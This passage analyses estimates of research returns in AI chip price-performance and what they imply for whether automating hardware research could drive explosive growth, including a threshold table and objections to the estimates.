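The final step, from 6 to 4, allows for r falling as researchers use up the easier improvements. A constant r already accounts for improvements getting steadily harder to find, so a further cut is justified only if the difficulty starts to grow faster.

The cut of a third is a guess about the future. Davidson's table offers some support for it, since r was 7.1 up to 2008 and 4.3 in the following decade, but the chain starts from a recent estimate, which already includes that decline. In the simple model of a physical limit, r would fall by a third when chips reached about 9% of their maximum price-performance, with roughly three and a half doublings left.

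Davidson and colleagues then reduce their estimate further because some experts think the current kind of chip is near its limits. They give no number for this reduction, but still expect r to be comfortably above 1.

The final value stays above 1 despite quite large errors in the historical r. The three factors in the chain multiply to 0.8, so the final value exceeds 1 as long as the historical r is above 1.25. Without the doubling for capability, they multiply to 0.4, and the historical r has to be above 2.5. The estimates of r from price-performance in 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic range from about 3.4 to 5.7, above both thresholds. The estimate from memory bandwidth per dollar is 1.1, below both.

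Based on this, Davidson and colleagues put the chance that the chip technology loop can sustain accelerating progress by itself at "very roughly" 65%. This figure ignores regulation and other human obstacles, so the probability that progress would actually accelerate is lower. They do not calculate the 65% from the chain, and a central estimate of 4 might seem to justify a higher probability.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* makes similar adjustments for software research. Its estimate of r has a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 60% chance that progress accelerates. If the estimate for chips had the same proportional uncertainty, the range around 4 would be 1.3 to 12, entirely above 1. The 65% presumably includes doubts about the method as well as its numbers. For example, the note warns that if extra computing did not produce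 more intelligent AI, every feedback loop that relies on more or better chips would weaken.

The note also combines loops by adding their r values. Adding Forethought's 1.2 for software to the 4 for chips gives 5.2. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that the two loops together accelerate at about 75%, only 10 percentage points higher than for chips alone, partly because the same mistaken assumption could weaken both loops.

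### The 20% threshold

In their 2026 paper on explosive growth, Davidson and colleagues take r = 5 for hardware from Bloom and colleagues and calculate how much research AI would have to automate. They find that automating 20% of hardware research tasks, with no automation elsewhere, is enough for explosive growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising without limit.

This result follows from the feedback formula with η = 1. If AI does 20% of the tasks, doubling AI labour multiplies research input by 2^0.2, or about 1.15. At r = 5, each doubling of price-performance takes 15% more research than the last, so the extra AI labour exactly offsets the growing difficulty. The threshold share of tasks is therefore 1/r, which is 33% at r = 3 and 50% at r = 2.

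The table shows how progress would respond below the threshold. It starts from 37% yearly growth in price-performance, the figure in the 2026 paper, and assumes that human research effort keeps growing at whatever rate produced that progress. Spending on AI researchers stays fixed, so their number rises only as chips improve.

| r | Research growth needed for 37% progress | Share of tasks AI must do for explosive growth | Long-run progress if AI does 10% | Long-run progress if AI does 20% |
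|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.4% | 20% | 67% a year | keeps accelerating |
| 3 | 12.3% | 33% | 48% a year | 74% a year |
| 2 | 18.5% | 50% | 42% a year | 49% a year |

The row for r = 3 also covers the case where only the cognitive part of research can be automated. In the 2025 note, cognitive labour is 60% of research inputs. If r is 5 for all inputs together, AI would have to do a third of the cognitive work to supply 20% of all inputs. Counting gains in capability at η = 2 would halve every threshold in the table.

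The 7.4% in the first row also appears in the 2026 paper, as the growth rate of hardware researchers. Davidson and colleagues calculated it by dividing 37% by an r of 5, so it isn't independent support for Bloom and colleagues' 6.8%. An r of 3 would have given 12.3%. Dividing 37% by 7.4% gives back the same 5, so it can't be used to check the estimate. The small gap between 7.4% and 6.8% reflects different figures for output growth and rounding in r. If the 37% is a compound rate, the log rate is 31.5% and the implied research growth is 6.3%.

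Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, that using AI to automate about 8% of tasks in every sector would double the economy's long-run growth rate, and automating 13% would make growth explosive. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much toward the threshold for explosive growth as automating one in final goods production, because hardware research has had much milder diminishing returns than other sectors.

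Those results also depend on r for chips, though less than the 20% figure does. If the loops add together, as in the 2025 note, a threshold of 13% implies a total strength of about 7.7, of which chips supply 5. By this rough calculation, replacing that 5 with 3 raises the threshold to about 18%, and replacing it with 2 raises it to about 21%.

Crossing the threshold need not produce rapid change. Suppose r is 5, λ is 1, human research stays constant and AI does 21% of hardware research. The 37% growth rate would at first rise by only 0.4% a year in relative terms, compared with about 30% a year under full automation. Davidson and colleagues likewise note that an economy just past the threshold could take many decades to reach extreme growth.

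### Objections to applying the estimate to AI researchers

The estimate of r = 5 comes from decades in which engineers and equipment grew together, so it may be too high for a loop in which AI multiplies the researchers while the equipment barely changes.

Davidson and colleagues accept a version of this objection. Their 13% threshold relies on the Cobb-Douglas form, in which work that only people can do never becomes a bottleneck. They cite a 2026 paper by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in which such bottlenecks gradually reduce the value of extra AI workers until the growth from adding them fades. They respond that AI can also take over new tasks, and that explosive growth remains possible if it does so fast enough. The question then becomes how fast automation proceeds, rather than how large r is. They call their result "a statement about possibility", and add that physical limits on building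 computing capacity could also prevent explosive growth.

Some critics doubt the growth model itself. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* argues that Bloom and colleagues did not settle the case for the semi-endogenous model, and that forecasters, including Davidson, have relied on it too heavily. The post cites a 2025 argument by Aghion and co-authors that firms may replace a product that has become too hard to improve with a new one that is easier to improve. Research on each old product would then show falling returns even if research as a whole did not. If this is true of chips, r = 5 describes the existing line of silicon processors, and AI researchers might get higher returns by working on another kind of computer.

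Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* addresses worries about physical limits by extrapolating the past relationship between research and progress, with r falling as limits approach. It does not study how much further current chips can improve. Progress under a new kind of hardware might be faster or slower, which is a reason to widen the range around r but gives no reason to expect the historical value to carry over.

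The reviewer of the 2023 report compares the exercise to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft, because the assumed equations could be completely wrong. The reviewer still found the model valuable as a baseline, and suggested starting it in 2012 to test how well it would have predicted the next ten years. A similar test for chips would estimate r from data up to 2008 and predict the next decade. In a rough version using Davidson's figures, with r at 7.1 and research growth at 5.4%, price-performance should have grown by 38% a year between 2008 and 2018, but it grew by 23%.

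Delays raise a separate problem. As the reviewer points out, growth can become infinite at some date only if the time between inventing an improvement and using it shrinks towards zero. For chips, that time includes manufacturing the new design and installing it in data centres. A fixed delay would still let the loop accelerate when its strength is above 1, but it would prevent growth from becoming infinite at any date.

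Other objections concern how AI researchers differ from people. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* assumes, for AI software, that AI perfectly substitutes for human researchers, so that each copy adds as much as another person would. Applying a human-era r to chips requires the same assumption. Copies of one model may all pursue the same ideas, which would lower λ and therefore r. Trammell and Korinek suggest that β may be lower for large AI systems, which would raise r. Neither effect can show up in data from before AI did much of the research.
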